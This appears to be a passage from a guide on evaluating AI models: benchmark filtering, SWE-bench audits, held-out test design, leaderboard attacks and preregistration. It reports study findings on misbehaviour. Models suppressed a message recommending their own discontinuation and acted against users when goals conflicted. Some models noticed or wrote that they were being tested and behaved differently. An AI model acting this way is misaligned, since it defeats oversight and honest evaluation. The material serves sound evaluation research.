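One good draft is weak evidence of a repair. If the old version left out the allergy in one draft out of five, it would pass a single check 80% of the time. The staff need 14 good drafts in a row to bring the chance that an unrepaired model would pass every check below 5%, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. To establish that the model now omits the allergy in fewer than 1% of drafts, they need about 300 in a row. All of these drafts test only one letter, and the supplier might have just added an instruction about penicillin, so the staff should also try other allergies and other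 patients.

A repair can also break something that used to work. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, checks for this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has some tests that fail until somebody fixes the bug, and others that pass both before and after the fix. OpenAI calls only the second kind regression tests, though many programmers also use the term for tests made from past failures. The hospital needs both kinds, so it should also save some letters that the model has always written well.

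### Filtering against one model

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 100 of the questions they miss are the same. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 200 questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. If the builder had kept the questions that B missed instead, the scores would be reversed. Running A again will recover the points it lost through bad luck, but not those it lost because the builder selected for its particular weaknesses.

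Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four datasets. Two datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, and two test common sense. The researchers filtered each dataset once with each model as the adversary, using an algorithm called AFLite. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

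Stronger adversaries generally left harder questions. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%. When the adversary was built from the same pretrained model as the one being tested, almost every model fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from one adversary to the next. Phang and colleagues point out that some of these changes are to be expected, because a few questions can decide the ranking when scores are close.

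Questions that people had written to fool a model showed signs of the same bias. Crowdworkers wrote two rounds of the ANLI dataset to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most of the other models scored about at chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. This evidence is thinner because only two of the models in the study had served as adversaries for such datasets. All 18 models are also small by current standards, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

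Filtering also raises the share of questions with doubtful official answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer. A model that answers 80% of the other 970 correctly will miss 194 of them, and will be marked wrong on all 30 faulty ones. If the builder keeps only the missed questions, the share of faulty ones rises from 3% to 13%. In the experiments with AFLite, human annotators agreed less about the questions that remained after filtering, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

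### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, plus a private set. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). They first had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without an image on two other versions of o1 as well. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could qualify if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed this screening, out of more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers then revised them and chose the best. The scores in the table come from a revised version of the paper.

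| Model | Used for screening | Score in the revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% (questions without images) |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% (questions without images) |

The four screening models scored above zero on questions chosen because those models had failed them. Phan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models answering inconsistently, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The exception for multiple-choice questions probably contributed too, and the reviewers' revisions may have as well.

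On the questions without images, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. Some of that gap may be due to the screening, because o1 had to answer a question incorrectly for it to be included, but o3-mini did not. We can't tell how much from the scores alone. The disadvantage was not large enough to put o1 below Grok 2, which was not used for screening. Screening with several models also spreads the disadvantage among them.

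Scores have risen a great deal since the benchmark's launch, when o1 led with 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Fortune (2025) reported 26.6% for OpenAI's deep research, an agent that can spend up to half an hour on a question. Live Science also reports that the record was 48.4% by 12 February 2026, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 53% later in 2026, the highest score up to then, although it refused 9% of the questions. Regression to the mean can't explain a rise this large, because it happens only once and had given the screening models about 8% at most. Unless the public questions leaked into training data, the newer models are much better at answering them.

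But the 53% score doesn't measure the share of hard academic questions that the model can answer, because the benchmark excludes those that the 2024 models could answer. If each of the 70,000 attempts had been a separate question, and a new model answered 53% of the 13,000 that qualified and all of the others, it would score about 91% on the whole collection. That collection would not be a fair sample of hard academic questions either, since the experts were trying to write questions that models would miss.

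The screening also makes it harder to compare models with people. Live Science gives a score of about 90% for human experts in their own fields. The builders removed questions that the models could answer, but had no such rule for questions that experts could answer. The screening therefore produced part of the gap between experts and the first models. Phan and colleagues acknowledge some of this when they call the low scores "partially by design".

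Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later had experts check samples of 200 questions, and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert counted as disagreement. A model with perfect knowledge might therefore score well below 100%, although an expert's disagreement does not always mean that the official answer is wrong.

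### Scenarios altered until the behaviour appears

Some behaviour is so rare that researchers see none of it in their first tests. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Propensity Inference*, a study of why language models sometimes act against their users' intentions. They built 11 scenarios, including one in which an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. The first versions typically produced no behaviour against users' intentions, so the researchers altered them until it appeared.

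They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, the mistake that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found in brain imaging. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings of a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, and runs each wording 100 times. The model misbehaves in 2% of runs whatever the wording, but by luck the worst wording will show about 5%. The researcher keeps that wording, removes the threat, and runs it another 100 times. The rate falls to about 2%, so it looks as if the model had been trying to protect itself, although the threat made no difference.

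The researcher could correct for luck by also running the chosen wording another 100 times with the threat. But a wording can also work because it happens to suit the version of the scenario the researcher developed it in. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their alterations on randomly chosen versions, which differed in whether they included threats, human oversight and ten other factors, and looked for alterations that raised the average rate. They also randomly chose which models to test. They registered their research questions and analysis in advance and listed where they departed from the plan, such as by leaving out three expensive models.

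The researchers also reported how much each factor changed the odds of misbehaviour, instead of treating the overall rate as the result. The overall rate would mean little, because it depends heavily on which scenarios they wrote and how often they ran each one. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, misbehaved in 89% of its runs in one scenario and in none of its 1,448 runs in another.

Across 23 models and more than 600,000 runs, giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, made misbehaviour more likely in 92% of the cases where these factors had a clear effect. A lucky choice of wording can't easily explain such consistency. Järviniemi and colleagues think circular analysis does not seriously undermine their main findings, but they don't know how well the findings apply to more natural situations. Random testing cannot settle that, because every version they tested came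 from a scenario they had altered to produce misbehaviour. Some models also wrote that they were being tested.

### Repairing only the failures

Evaluators who suspect a benchmark has faulty tests naturally start with the problems that good models keep failing. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

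The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description did not require. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

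OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have such faults, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit still shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty.

OpenAI also checked the whole benchmark for signs that models had seen the problems in training, but it describes no similar review of the tests for the other 362 problems. Reviewing only the problems a model failed can uncover tests that reject correct solutions, but not tests that accepted the model's wrong ones. Fixing only the first kind of error can raise the number of solutions marked correct but never lower it.

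Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, and all 82 faulty problems are among its failures. Somebody removes the faulty problems and recalculates the score. Suppose also that the tests wrongly accepted 20 of the 400 solutions (the 20 is invented for this example).

| Repair | Solved | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 500 | 80.0% |
| Remove the 82 faulty problems | 400 | 418 | 95.7% |
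| Also count the 20 wrong solutions as failures | 380 | 418 | 90.9% |

In this example, repairing only the failures makes the score almost five points too high. The unrepaired score was too low by a larger margin, so a partial repair can still be an improvement. Partial repair becomes dangerous when a provider stops as soon as the score reaches the pass mark. An auditor can avoid this by drawing problems at random from both the passes and the failures, and not telling the reviewers which are which.

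OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, without publishing a repaired score, and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems too. The 30% is a share of all the public problems, so it is not comparable with the 59.4%, which is a share of problems that o3 had trouble with.

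### Claims that known failures can support

A single letter that omits an allergy refutes the claim that the model never omits one. This is true however long the staff searched for the letter, provided the failure is real and not a grader's mistake. Repeated success on a saved case, and on new cases like it, can support the claim that the supplier has fixed a known fault.

A collection of failures cannot show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the staff did not choose the cases by how often they occur. OpenAI's comparison of difficult prompts with ordinary traffic belongs with prospective tests.

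An updated model can pass every old failure and still be unfit for use, even if those failures are harder than ordinary work, because it may have become worse at other tasks. Suppose the old version failed 200 of the hospital's 1,000 letters, and an update passes all 200 but fails 160 of the 800 that the old version passed. The update scores 100% on the test made from old failures but 84% on all 1,000 letters, below the hospital's pass mark of 85%.

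The hospital can still use the failed letters to estimate the model's overall success rate if it also kept the letters that the model passed. In the original example, the model failed 20% of the letters on the first run and passed 80%. The staff can draw 100 letters at random from each group and run the unchanged model on them again. The model will pass about 25% of the letters it failed before and about 94% of those it passed. Weighting each result by its group's share gives 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 94%, or about 80%, which is the model's true success rate on these letters. A benchmark builder who discards every question that a model answers correctly cannot make this calculation.

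## Held-out tests: drawing them, guarding them and knowing when they are spent

The hospital could repair the test by grading new letters, whether it had chosen its use from a list of scores, a subgroup or a set of failures. Those letters make up a held-out test if nobody who built the model or chose the claim has seen them. But the hospital could still pick easy letters, let the supplier see them, or reuse them so often that they are no longer new.

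### Drawing and sealing the letters

Suppose the hospital now claims that the model writes acceptable letters at least 85% of the time for patients with one illness. It can test this as follows:

1. Define the sampling frame, the list or stream of real cases from which the test items come. The intended use determines the frame. Here it is every referral that the adult clinics requested in the past year for a patient with one recorded diagnosis.
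2. Draw referrals from the frame with a random number generator, so that nobody can favour tidy ones.
3. Seal them. A custodian outside the project keeps the records, and neither the supplier nor the project team sees them.
4. Fix the version of the model, the prompt, the graders, their written standard and the pass mark.
5. Open the set once, grade every draft and report the result, whatever it is.

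The records office can easily get the first step wrong by taking the frame from letters that doctors sent. That frame will miss the requests that doctors gave up on because the record was incomplete, and the model will receive those requests too. If they make up 15% of all requests, and the model succeeds on half of them and on 90% of the rest, its true success rate is 84%, but the test will measure 90%.

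A random draw also contains few rare cases. If one patient in twenty needs an interpreter, 280 letters will include only about 14 for such patients. The hospital can draw extra letters for this group, as long as it gives the group its true 5% weight when it calculates the overall rate.

Sealing the letters does not prevent grading mistakes. If graders accept one in five bad letters, a model with a true success rate of 82% will appear to reach 85.6%, and a larger sample will only make the hospital more confident in the wrong figure. The custodian can check the graders beforehand by giving them letters with planted errors.

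### Holding back letters, clinics or months

The hospital can hold back more than single letters, and the choice determines what a good score means.

| Held back | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | random referrals from the clinics that supplied the practice letters | the model does as well on other letters from those clinics in the same period |
| Sites or users | every referral from clinics that the team never used in development | the model does as well in clinics that are new to it |
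| Later periods | every referral from the months after development ended | the model still does as well after patients, forms and habits have changed |

Even a hospital that holds back only individual items should keep all of a patient's referrals together, either in the practice set or in the held-out test. A patient with asthma may have three nearly identical referrals in a year. If two of them were in the practice set, the team has probably already adjusted the prompt to suit the third.

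A hospital group that will use the model only in its own clinics has little need to hold back whole clinics, but a supplier that sells to other hospitals does. The number of clinics then matters as well as the number of letters, because letters from one clinic share doctors and record templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends the standard correction for clustering, which divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per cluster and ρ measures how closely results within a cluster resemble each other. If ρ is 0.02, 280 letters from four clinics are equivalent to only about 118 independent letters, while ten letters from each of 28 clinics are equivalent to about 237.

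Holding back data from a later period also helps because a model cannot have learned test items that did not exist when it was trained. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but leaked solutions to the older ones are a simpler explanation.

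If the hospital tests the model on data from new clinics in new months and the score falls, it won't know whether the change of clinics or the change of months caused the drop. A second test set, from the old clinics in the new months, would separate the two effects.

### How many letters to draw

With 100 new letters, the hospital needed 92 acceptable ones to claim an 85% success rate. This rule protects it from an unfit model but often rejects a fit one, since a model that truly succeeds on 90% of letters would reach 92 only about 32% of the time. The hospital therefore has to choose both the tolerated error and the test's power, which is the chance that a model with a given true rate passes.

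For a pass mark *p₀* and a true rate *p₁*, the usual approximation for the number of items is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + 0.842 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))) / (*p₁* − *p₀*)]²

The figure 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided error of 5%, and 0.842 to a power of 80%. The next table applies the formula to a pass mark of 85%.

| True success rate | Letters needed |
|---|---|
| 87% | about 1,900 |
| 90% | about 280 |
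| 95% | about 60 |

With 280 letters, the hospital can make the claim if at least 249 of them (89%) are acceptable. A provider that expects its model to only just reach the pass mark has to grade far more items than one that expects to clear it comfortably. Looking at exploratory results first is useful because providers can reduce the grading by choosing a use in which the model is well above the pass mark.

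### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures, such as a letter that names the wrong patient, should almost never happen. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the hospital needs 2,995 letters without one such failure. A model that failed at exactly that rate would get through that many without a failure just under 5% of the time (0.999²⁹⁹⁵). If one letter does fail, the hospital needs about 4,700 in all, with no others failing. Good models will often miss this standard too. A model that fails once in 2,000 letters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 without a failure.

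Kaur makes the same calculation for safety tests that try to provoke harmful answers. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its true rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. That rules out a rate of 1%, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000. Ruling out 1% takes only 299 prompts, whereas a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on all 520. Kaur uses these figures against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, because a result with no harmful answers does support a claim about common harms.

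Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit on one. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved a harm rate of 1%.

For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence, such as a skilled search for the failure. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's search would find a harmful answer in a dangerous model 90% of the time and in an acceptable model 10% of the time. One unsuccessful search would divide the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A real team would have to measure its success rate on a model it already knew was dangerous, which few laboratories report having done.

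The evaluator also has to say what counts as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 held-out prompts had led to an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, but the card did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so the rate that matters to them is the share of answers that are harmful, which cannot be calculated from the published figures. The hospital would have the same problem if it drafted each letter five times and reported only how many patients had at least one bad draft.

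### How repeated looks use up a test set

If the model fails, the hospital has to collect another 280 letters before testing an improved prompt. The team learns something about the particular letters from each score, so if it reuses them, the next prompt may suit those letters without suiting others.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a held-out set can inflate accuracy. They generated 20,000 rows, each with 10,000 random attributes, and gave each row one of two labels at random, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new rows. They trained on half of the rows and held out the rest. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and built a simple classifier from the 500 that correlated most strongly in the training half. Its accuracy was over 63%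 on both halves because, as in the circular brain-imaging analysis, the held-out data had helped to choose the attributes.

How quickly a set wears out depends on how much the custodian tells the team. Suppose the custodian says only "pass" or "fail", and testing ends at the first pass. When the team writes its third prompt, it has learned from the sealed letters only that the first two prompts failed. It would have written the same third prompt after any two failures, so it cannot have fitted that prompt to chance features of the letters. The hospital can then use the simple correction for multiple tests, dividing the 5% error it tolerates by the largest number of attempts it will allow. Allowing five attempts would require about 470 letters instead of 280, and allowing ten would require about 550.

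This is a special case of a counting argument that Dwork and colleagues use. If the feedback can take only a few forms, it can lead to only a few later choices, and the team can correct for all of them. Exact scores remove this protection, because each can take hundreds of values and each value could lead the team to write a different prompt.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a way to answer many more questions from one sealed set. The analyst works freely on a training set and sends each question, such as the accuracy of the latest version, to a program called Thresholdout. The program works as follows:

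1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the sealed set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training-set answer. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the sealed-set answer with random noise added, and takes one off a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

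The budget defines exactly when a test set is spent. A question uses none of it when the answers on both sets agree, so the number of questions the analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set. The number of overfitted answers that Thresholdout can correct grows at most with the square of that size. On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, the threshold the researchers had set.

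A hospital could not rely on the formal guarantee. Suppose it wants to ask 100 questions and accepts a 5% chance that any answer is wrong by more than five points. With the constants in the proof, it would need more than five million graded letters, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use and chose looser settings for their experiment. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a related method that returns only yes or no and so covers a wider class of hypotheses. With only a few hundred letters, strictly limiting the number of pass-or-fail attempts is more practical.

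### The Ladder

The problem is harder in competitions, because hundreds of teams want to see their scores while they work. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, publishes scores on one part of the hidden data and ranks the teams on another part at the end. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* how easily a team could inflate its public score. The team submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each list it keeps is, by luck, slightly more accurate than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 500 random lists, the vote would score about 58% although the team knows nothing about the task.

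Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each submission with the team's previous best. If the new score is better by at least a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't tell a slightly worse submission from a much worse one. Random guesses rarely beat the previous best, and each improvement makes the next one less likely, so the attacker gets very little information to combine.

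For *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the error of an ordinary leaderboard under this attack grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of (log(*kn*)/*n*), which hardly rises as submissions accumulate. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the ranking of a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and it changed very little. This protection assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

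Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why reusing a held-out test often does little harm in practice. Developers who respond only when a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

That explanation is weaker for language models, which developers often compare on several tasks at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a model can then be "best" in many ways, depending on how the tasks are weighted, and that each new best reveals something about the hidden items. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

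Allouah and Duchi tested this with an attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the program received the task scores of every rule that no earlier rule had beaten on all tasks, the combined rule falsely took first place in 95% of trials on average. When it received only new records in the overall score, the figure was 49%. They leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, a custodian who gives suppliers a separate score for every clinic, age group and type of error uses up the test set faster than one who gives a single verdict.

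### Have developers worn out their benchmarks?

The best-known check is the ImageNet retest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took the photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave paid workers the original instructions for selecting them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new set, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

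Recht and colleagues consider three explanations for the fall. With 10,000 photographs, luck in the draw could account for only about one point. The results also count against the second explanation, that developers had fitted their models to the old test set through years of reuse. If they had, the newest models should have gained the least on the new test, but each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The remaining explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

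Small differences in how workers selected photographs had therefore distorted the results more than a decade of reusing the test set. This suggests the hospital should worry at least as much about its sampling frame as about how often it uses its test set. The retest is old, though, and Koyejo warns that its reassuring result about rankings does not extend to leaked items.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) provide newer evidence, some of it on language models, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose the best of 30 settings for each, using either separate data or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark. But on the three benchmarks they report in most detail, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Rankings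 barely changed when every model was tuned the same way.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. This advice is reasonable for ranking models but poor for claiming that a model is fit for deployment, because a small gain can push it over the pass mark. Their language models also had at most 142 million parameters, and their main experiments covered only 30 settings, far fewer than a large developer might try.

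Leaked items do more damage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked items, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. So the stable ranking of the ImageNet models does not show that rankings will hold when developers, knowingly or not, train on the answers.

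A lower score on reworded items is an easily checked warning sign that a test may be spent. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two small language models became less accurate when science questions from the public ARC benchmark were paraphrased. Such a drop can mean that a model remembers the original questions or that it is sensitive to wording in general.

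The custodian can check more directly by occasionally drawing a small fresh set from the same frame. If the same model does much better on the old set than on the fresh one, the old set is spent. With 280 letters in each set and a success rate near 90%, a gap of less than about five points could easily be luck.

### Private items with a public design

A held-out test is hard to keep secret when the model runs on its supplier's computers. Truong and colleagues point out that anyone who tests such a model has to send it every question, and the supplier may log them. They recommend keeping the test's content private, including the questions, the answers and the rule for combining scores, and replacing it regularly. They also recommend publishing the test's design, which covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

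One model for guarding a held-out test is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. HELM, a set of language-model tests from Stanford, publishes almost everything, so anyone can check its results, but developers can also train on its questions. Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboard private, but it also supplies training data to AI developers, and that data may resemble the tests.

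Some people want everything public, because secrecy makes faults harder to find and can favour insiders. OpenAI's auditors, for example, could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read them. Others would keep the scoring rules and design secret as well as the items, since models can memorise anything published. A custodian can partly address the concerns about secrecy by publishing each set of items after retiring it. Outsiders could then look for faults in the old items, and developers would gain nothing directly from training on them.

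The US standards agency NIST began a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites outside organisations to contribute datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the data in an isolated environment. It plans to publish each model's scores with the dataset, task, metric and a measure of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

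AITE brings the models to the data, which avoids the leak through suppliers' computers. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. How long each dataset remains useful will depend on how many versions a developer may submit and how much detail it gets back. The first tasks also don't test models on referral letters. A hospital group might do better to offer its own letters as a dataset, since NIST promises contributors measurements of how leading models perform on their data.

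### Faults that remain in a sealed test

Sealing a test does not improve its metric. If a hospital grades letters with the checklist of names, doses and dates, it can draw, guard and open the test set perfectly and still approve letters that specialists cannot use. This is a failure of construct validity, and a larger sealed set would not fix it.

Keeping a test sealed also doesn't correct for drawing its items from an unrepresentative pool. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another safety benchmark, with 9,089 requests from real users. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. That may not matter to an evaluator who cares only about deliberate attacks, because the real requests were a sample of ordinary use. But without some reason to think that a test resembles real use, even a perfect score sets no limit on how often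 the model fails in deployment, because all the failures could be in cases that the test almost never includes.

A sealed set can also fail if the model detects that it is being tested, as some models do, and behaves differently. Sealing doesn't prevent this, because the model still sees the items when it answers. If 280 referral requests arrive within an hour, all with the patients' names blacked out, they look unlike a clinic's usual work. The custodian can make them less conspicuous by leaving the records as doctors would see them and sending them through the hospital's ordinary software at the usual pace.

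## Prospective tests: fixing the claim before the outcomes exist

The sealed letters in a held-out test concern patients the hospital has already seen, so everyone must trust that the custodian kept them sealed. Testing the model on referrals that no doctor has requested yet requires less trust. In such a prospective test, the evaluator fixes the model, the method and the pass mark before the outcomes exist. Evaluators can prove this order by preregistration, which means lodging a dated record of the hypothesis, method and pass mark before anyone knows the results.

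Drug researchers adopted registration first, and psychologists and economists followed after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro recounts that in a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if registration stops researchers from picking the analysis that gives the most favorable result.

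### Registering the hospital's test

The hospital still wants to claim that the model writes acceptable letters at least 85% of the time for patients with one illness. It can test the claim prospectively in five steps:

1. Freeze the system. The hospital records the exact model version, the prompt word for word, the settings and the surrounding software. Vaccaro would also have it record the date of access, because a provider can change how a model behaves without changing its name.
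2. Register the claim. The record states which patients count, what makes a letter acceptable, the pass mark and the number of letters (280, of which 249 must be acceptable). It also says how the hospital will treat refusals, empty drafts and crashes, and that it chose referral letters as the best of twenty kinds of paperwork.
3. Collect new outcomes. From a date after the registration, the model drafts a letter for every eligible referral until there are 280. Doctors go on writing the real letters, so no patient depends on an untested draft.
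4. Score blind. Graders see the drafts mixed with doctors' letters and don't know which is which.
5. Report the result and every deviation from the plan, with the reason for it.

The rule about crashes and refusals can determine whether the model passes. Suppose 244 of the 280 drafts are acceptable, five too few to pass. If the hospital then decides that ten of the 36 failures were technical faults and drops them, 244 of the remaining 270 drafts are acceptable. Only 240 would be needed, so the model passes.

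*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) shows how strictly an evaluator can lock such a plan. Zhang asked three models to work out the laws of invented worlds, such as one in which force is proportional to speed. Before collecting any results for the study, Zhang put the predictions, prompts and pass criteria for each world in a file and calculated its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The testing program stopped if the model version that answered a request was not the registered one. To correct a flaw in the plan, Zhang had to publish a new version and leave the old one in place. Zhang also registered a rule that people would check the grading if the two language models acting as judges disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs.

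### An eye-screening trial with pass marks

Medicine has an early example of an AI system that met pass marks set in advance. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and refers patients who show more than mild damage from diabetes. Before the trial, its developers froze the program and set two main pass marks: it had to detect at least 85% of patients with that level of damage (sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of those without it (specificity).

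The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues reported the results in 2018 in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care practices, where ordinary staff took the photographs after brief training. An independent centre used more detailed images to judge who had the disease. The program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. The FDA authorised it that year.

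The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been below 85%. The observed sensitivity was above the 85% mark, but the hospital's rule is stricter because it requires enough successes to make a true rate below the mark unlikely.

Performance on routine photographs was different again. Shah, Clarida and colleagues ran IDx-DR on photographs of 2,680 people from a screening programme in Valencia (*Validation of Automated Screening for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2021). The program flagged all 111 people with referable disease but cleared only 81.8% of the others, just under the trial's pass mark for specificity. Local ophthalmologists had graded these photographs, so part of the difference may come from the graders. Since only 4% of the people had the disease, about four in five of those flagged did not. A clinic would need to know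 this before deciding how many specialist appointments to reserve, and could not work it out from the two pass marks alone.

### When anyone can already run the test

Registration protected the eye-screening trial because nobody could photograph the patients before they arrived. It protects much less when the model is public and the test items already exist, because a supplier can try fifty prompts, register the one that passes, and present the next run as the first. Zhang's models were all public when Zhang tested them, so Zhang could have tried the plan before locking it. The hash only rules out changes made afterwards. There is no sign that Zhang did this, but readers have to trust that it didn't happen.

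A supplier could also register several plans privately and mention only the one that succeeded. AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking near-identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework does so by eventually making every registration public.

Registration gives strong protection only if some necessary part of the test does not exist yet. The hospital waits for new patients, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes waiting for a new model.

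### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues address research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of documents. A researcher can keep adjusting the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. This is a form of p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one reaches statistical significance. Under their protocol, the researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with a precise rule for which future models are eligible. The first eligible model released afterwards provides the confirmatory result. Because that model did not exist when the procedure was registered, the researcher can't have adjusted the prompt to suit it.

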